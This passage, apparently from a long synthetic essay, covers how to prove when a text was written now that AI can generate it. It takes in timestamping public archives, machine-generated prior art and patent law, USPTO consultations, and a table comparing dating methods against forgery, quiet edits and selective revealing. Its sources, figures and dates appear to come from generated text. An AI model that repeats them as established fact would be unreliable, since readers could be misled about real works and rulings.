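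Johnson weakens this argument by mentioning that machine-written articles had already topped social media charts without readers noticing. For an ordinary blog post, a stamp from 2015 would be much better evidence of a human author than one from 2021. But no language model in 2021 could have found a correct solution to an open problem in combinatorics, so a stamp from May 2021 on the disputed page would rule out a machine as the source of the proof, though perhaps not of the sentences around it. A stamp from December 2026 would show only that the page existed by then, since current models can write both the proof and the surrounding text.

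If a timestamp from before fluent text generators stops being reliable, nobody can replace it. Johnson worries that Bitcoin will fall out of favour and suggests stamping its whole ledger in a successor before the miners leave. People would have to do this again each time they moved to a new ledger, and a single gap would break the chain of evidence.

### Should someone stamp every archive now?

In *Time-stamping*, a forum post from early 2023, Axel Svensson argued that somebody should immediately hash the world's public archives, anchor the result and keep doing so. Tools for making fakes will probably improve faster than tools for detecting them. But if a document is stamped today, a forger could only have used today's tools to make it, while readers in 2035 can examine it with 2035's detectors. The stamps should therefore become more valuable as fakes improve, and text that nobody stamps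 now will lack this protection.

Svensson estimated that the Internet Archive held 780 billion items. At 64 bytes per item for the hashes and the tree, the proofs would take about 50 terabytes, or a few hundred dollars' worth of disks. He guessed that the whole project would cost less than $100,000 a year.

Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- **It would cost more than that.** One commenter put a full-time engineer alone at $130,000 to $250,000 a year. Another pointed out that computers would have to read the entire archive, which holds more than 100 petabytes. Svensson conceded that his budget was rough. At one gigabyte a second, a hundred computers could hash it all in about 12 days, but only if they were close to the disks.
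- **The Internet Archive is already trustworthy.** It would be very surprising if it backdated anything, a commenter wrote. Svensson replied that a government could put pressure on an archive, or an employee could have a connection to a suspect. The Archive.today affair has since made his reply much more convincing.
- **It isn't urgent.** If the Archive honestly records that it saved a page in May, a stamp in June protects that record. A delay therefore does little harm as long as the stamps come before anyone tampers with the archive. Svensson became slightly less sure of the urgency.
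- **Files change.** If an image host compresses its pictures again, they no longer match their hashes. Svensson's answer was to prove the date of the archived copy and then argue about whether the difference matters. This works only if the archived copy survives.

Someone also asked what would happen if 20% of content remained unstamped. Svensson answered that the other 80% would still have protection, and that nobody should reject a page only because it has no stamp. As with missing snapshots, how much a missing stamp counts against a page depends on how common stamps are. A reader who first gave a page a 50% chance of being genuine would lower that to 17% after finding no stamp if 80% of genuine old pages had one, but only to 49.7% if 1% did. The combinatorics page is close to the second case.

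Timestamping private messages could help people prove that leaked emails are real. Email providers such as Google sign messages, and a commenter mentioned that the cryptographer Matthew Green wants Google to publish its old signing keys to prevent such proof. Timestamps on the signatures would defeat that plan. Svensson hoped that Green was wrong but hadn't examined the argument. Green's concern seems a good reason to let owners decide whether to stamp their private mail and to begin with public web pages, where stamping would be well worth several times Svensson's budget.

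### 570 million inventions

Patents offer a real example of dated text in enormous quantities. An invention must be new to be patented, so *prior art*, roughly anything public before the application, can defeat a patent. In 2016 Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art, a program that recombines text from US patents and publishes the results to make the ideas unpatentable. Reben writes in *All Prior Art* that he expects most of its inventions to be nonsense, but that publishing millions of them costs almost nothing.

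The program generated about 36,000 ideas a minute, according to Nutter's *Computer Generated Prior Art*. *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (Schneider, 2022) reports that it had published more than 570 million by March 2022. One anchored root could date all of them, although a person who spent one minute on each would need about 4,750 working years to read them.

Archives and crawlers hold up less well than timestamps. If the web doubles in size and an archive's capacity stays the same, the archive is about half as likely to save any particular obscure page, so a missing snapshot becomes even weaker evidence that the page didn't exist.

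Volume threatens simple inventions. A field with 10,000 known components has about 50 million possible pairs, and a program that never repeated a pair could publish them all in a day at Reben's rate. Publishing all 8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five would take 44 million years at the same rate.

Reben's All Prior Art puts the date in the title of each text. Schneider quotes one title that begins with 1461187725, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 20 April 2016. Reben's own software supplies this number, so it is no better evidence than a date printed on a web page, although Schneider writes that it ensures the text predates a target patent. Anyone who used the text to challenge a patent would need a snapshot or an outside timestamp.

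A company could also publish ideas in bulk for its own benefit. *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* (Villasenor, 2024) describes how a company might have AI write a huge database of inventions, publish it, and only then search it for anything useful. US law gives inventors a year to apply for a patent after publishing their own idea, while the publication blocks everyone else from patenting it. This is another form of selective revealing, because the company has a year to choose which inventions to claim.

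### Does machine-written text count as prior art?

Schneider thinks it does, because US patent law doesn't require a person to have written it. However, no federal court opinion on prior art had cited the project by March 2022.

Villasenor disagrees. US courts ask whether a skilled person making a reasonable effort could have found the text. In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that a graduate student's report on a university web page didn't count, because Groupon hadn't shown that a search engine would have led to it or that the site was a prominent place for such work. Villasenor argues that a text buried among millions of mostly meaningless ones should fail both tests, because people would have to know the invention already to search for it. He acknowledges that a publisher could respond by posting a list of search queries that lead to every entry.

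The argument from nonsense is weaker now that models can write coherent designs instead of shuffling old sentences. If a machine-written idea is useful and easy to find, it would be odd to let somebody patent it later. Whether people could have found the text therefore seems a better test than whether a person wrote it. For the combinatorics page, it could similarly help to ask whether a specialist who knew the problem, but not the solution, could have found the page before June 2025.

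The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked whether prior art needs a human author, and at what volume machine-written texts might make it too hard to get a patent or to find relevant prior art. It also asked how to treat texts with invented facts. If a published text describes every part of an invention, the office currently presumes that the invention works as described, and the applicant has to prove otherwise.

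The request did not change any rules, and the office doesn't seem to have settled the question since. By spring 2026, the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page listed guidance on inventorship and several other subjects but none on machine-written prior art. IPWatchdog's May overview, *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), doesn't mention any either. The existing tests therefore still apply.

The uncertainty mostly hurts applicants and their lawyers. SLW's *Are Fake Papers Prior Art?* warns that the examiners' manual doesn't seem to let applicants dismiss a text because of its source. In Managing Intellectual Property's *Prior art problems* (2024), one lawyer asked how anyone would know which of millions or billions of documents deserve attention.

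Patent examiners' search habits have so far provided some protection. In NPR's *Can silly patents help fight frivolous lawsuits* (2016), Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that Reben's project would help, because examiners tend to search narrow sources such as technical journals. IPWatchdog reports that the AI search tool the patent office began testing with applicants in October 2025 covers only patent documents. Such narrow searches exclude machine-written websites, but they also miss genuine inventions that people described on ordinary websites.

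Filing a provisional patent application, a preliminary filing that secures a date, costs money, but splitting a long application into shorter ones can reduce the fees. At April 2024 rates, a small company paid $456 to file one 200-page provisional application, but a total of $240 to file two of 100 pages each. Villasenor suggests changing these fees or limiting how many provisional applications a later application can rely on. Either change would make it more expensive to file thousands of machine-written guesses.

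### How the methods compare

For quiet edits, the table assumes that somebody stamped, saved or logged the page before the edit.

| Method | New page, old date | Quiet edit | Planted solution | Selective revealing | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Holds in part: forgers can't get an old one, but most genuine pages have none | Holds: the new text doesn't match the old hash | Holds in part: most real earlier solutions have no stamp either | Fails: every guess gets a genuine stamp | Holds: a billion files need only 30 hashes per proof |
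| Web snapshot | Holds in part: archives miss many pages | Holds: the stored file shows the old text | Holds in part: an old copy without the proof exposes it, but there may be no copy | Holds in part: copies of wrong guesses may survive | Holds in part: archives save a smaller share of the web |
| Page date or search filter | Fails: the owner sets the date | Fails: the old date can stay on the page | Fails: filters often trust the false date | Fails: the author can backdate the right guess | Fails: software can date a million pages as easily as one |
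| AI-text detector | Holds in part: it can't date human writing | Holds in part: it may flag the added passage | Holds in part: a chatbot may only have tidied a genuine proof | Fails: it can't count hidden guesses | Holds in part: false flags pile up |
| Provenance record or watermark | Holds in part: forgers can strip or avoid it | Holds in part: the owner can remove a broken record | Holds in part: paraphrasing weakens a watermark | Fails: the author can sign every guess | Holds in part: it helps filter only labelled text |
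| Public log with full disclosure | Holds in part: few authors keep one | Holds: the log has the old hash | Holds in part: earlier authors may have no log | Holds in part: an author may have a second, secret log | Holds in part: a fee per entry limits floods |
| Anchored training data | Holds in part: a newer page can't be in that dataset, but the model may have used other data | Holds in part: the same limit applies to the edited text | Holds in part: it can't show who solved the problem first | Fails: a developer can anchor several datasets | Holds: proofs stay short even for ten billion documents |
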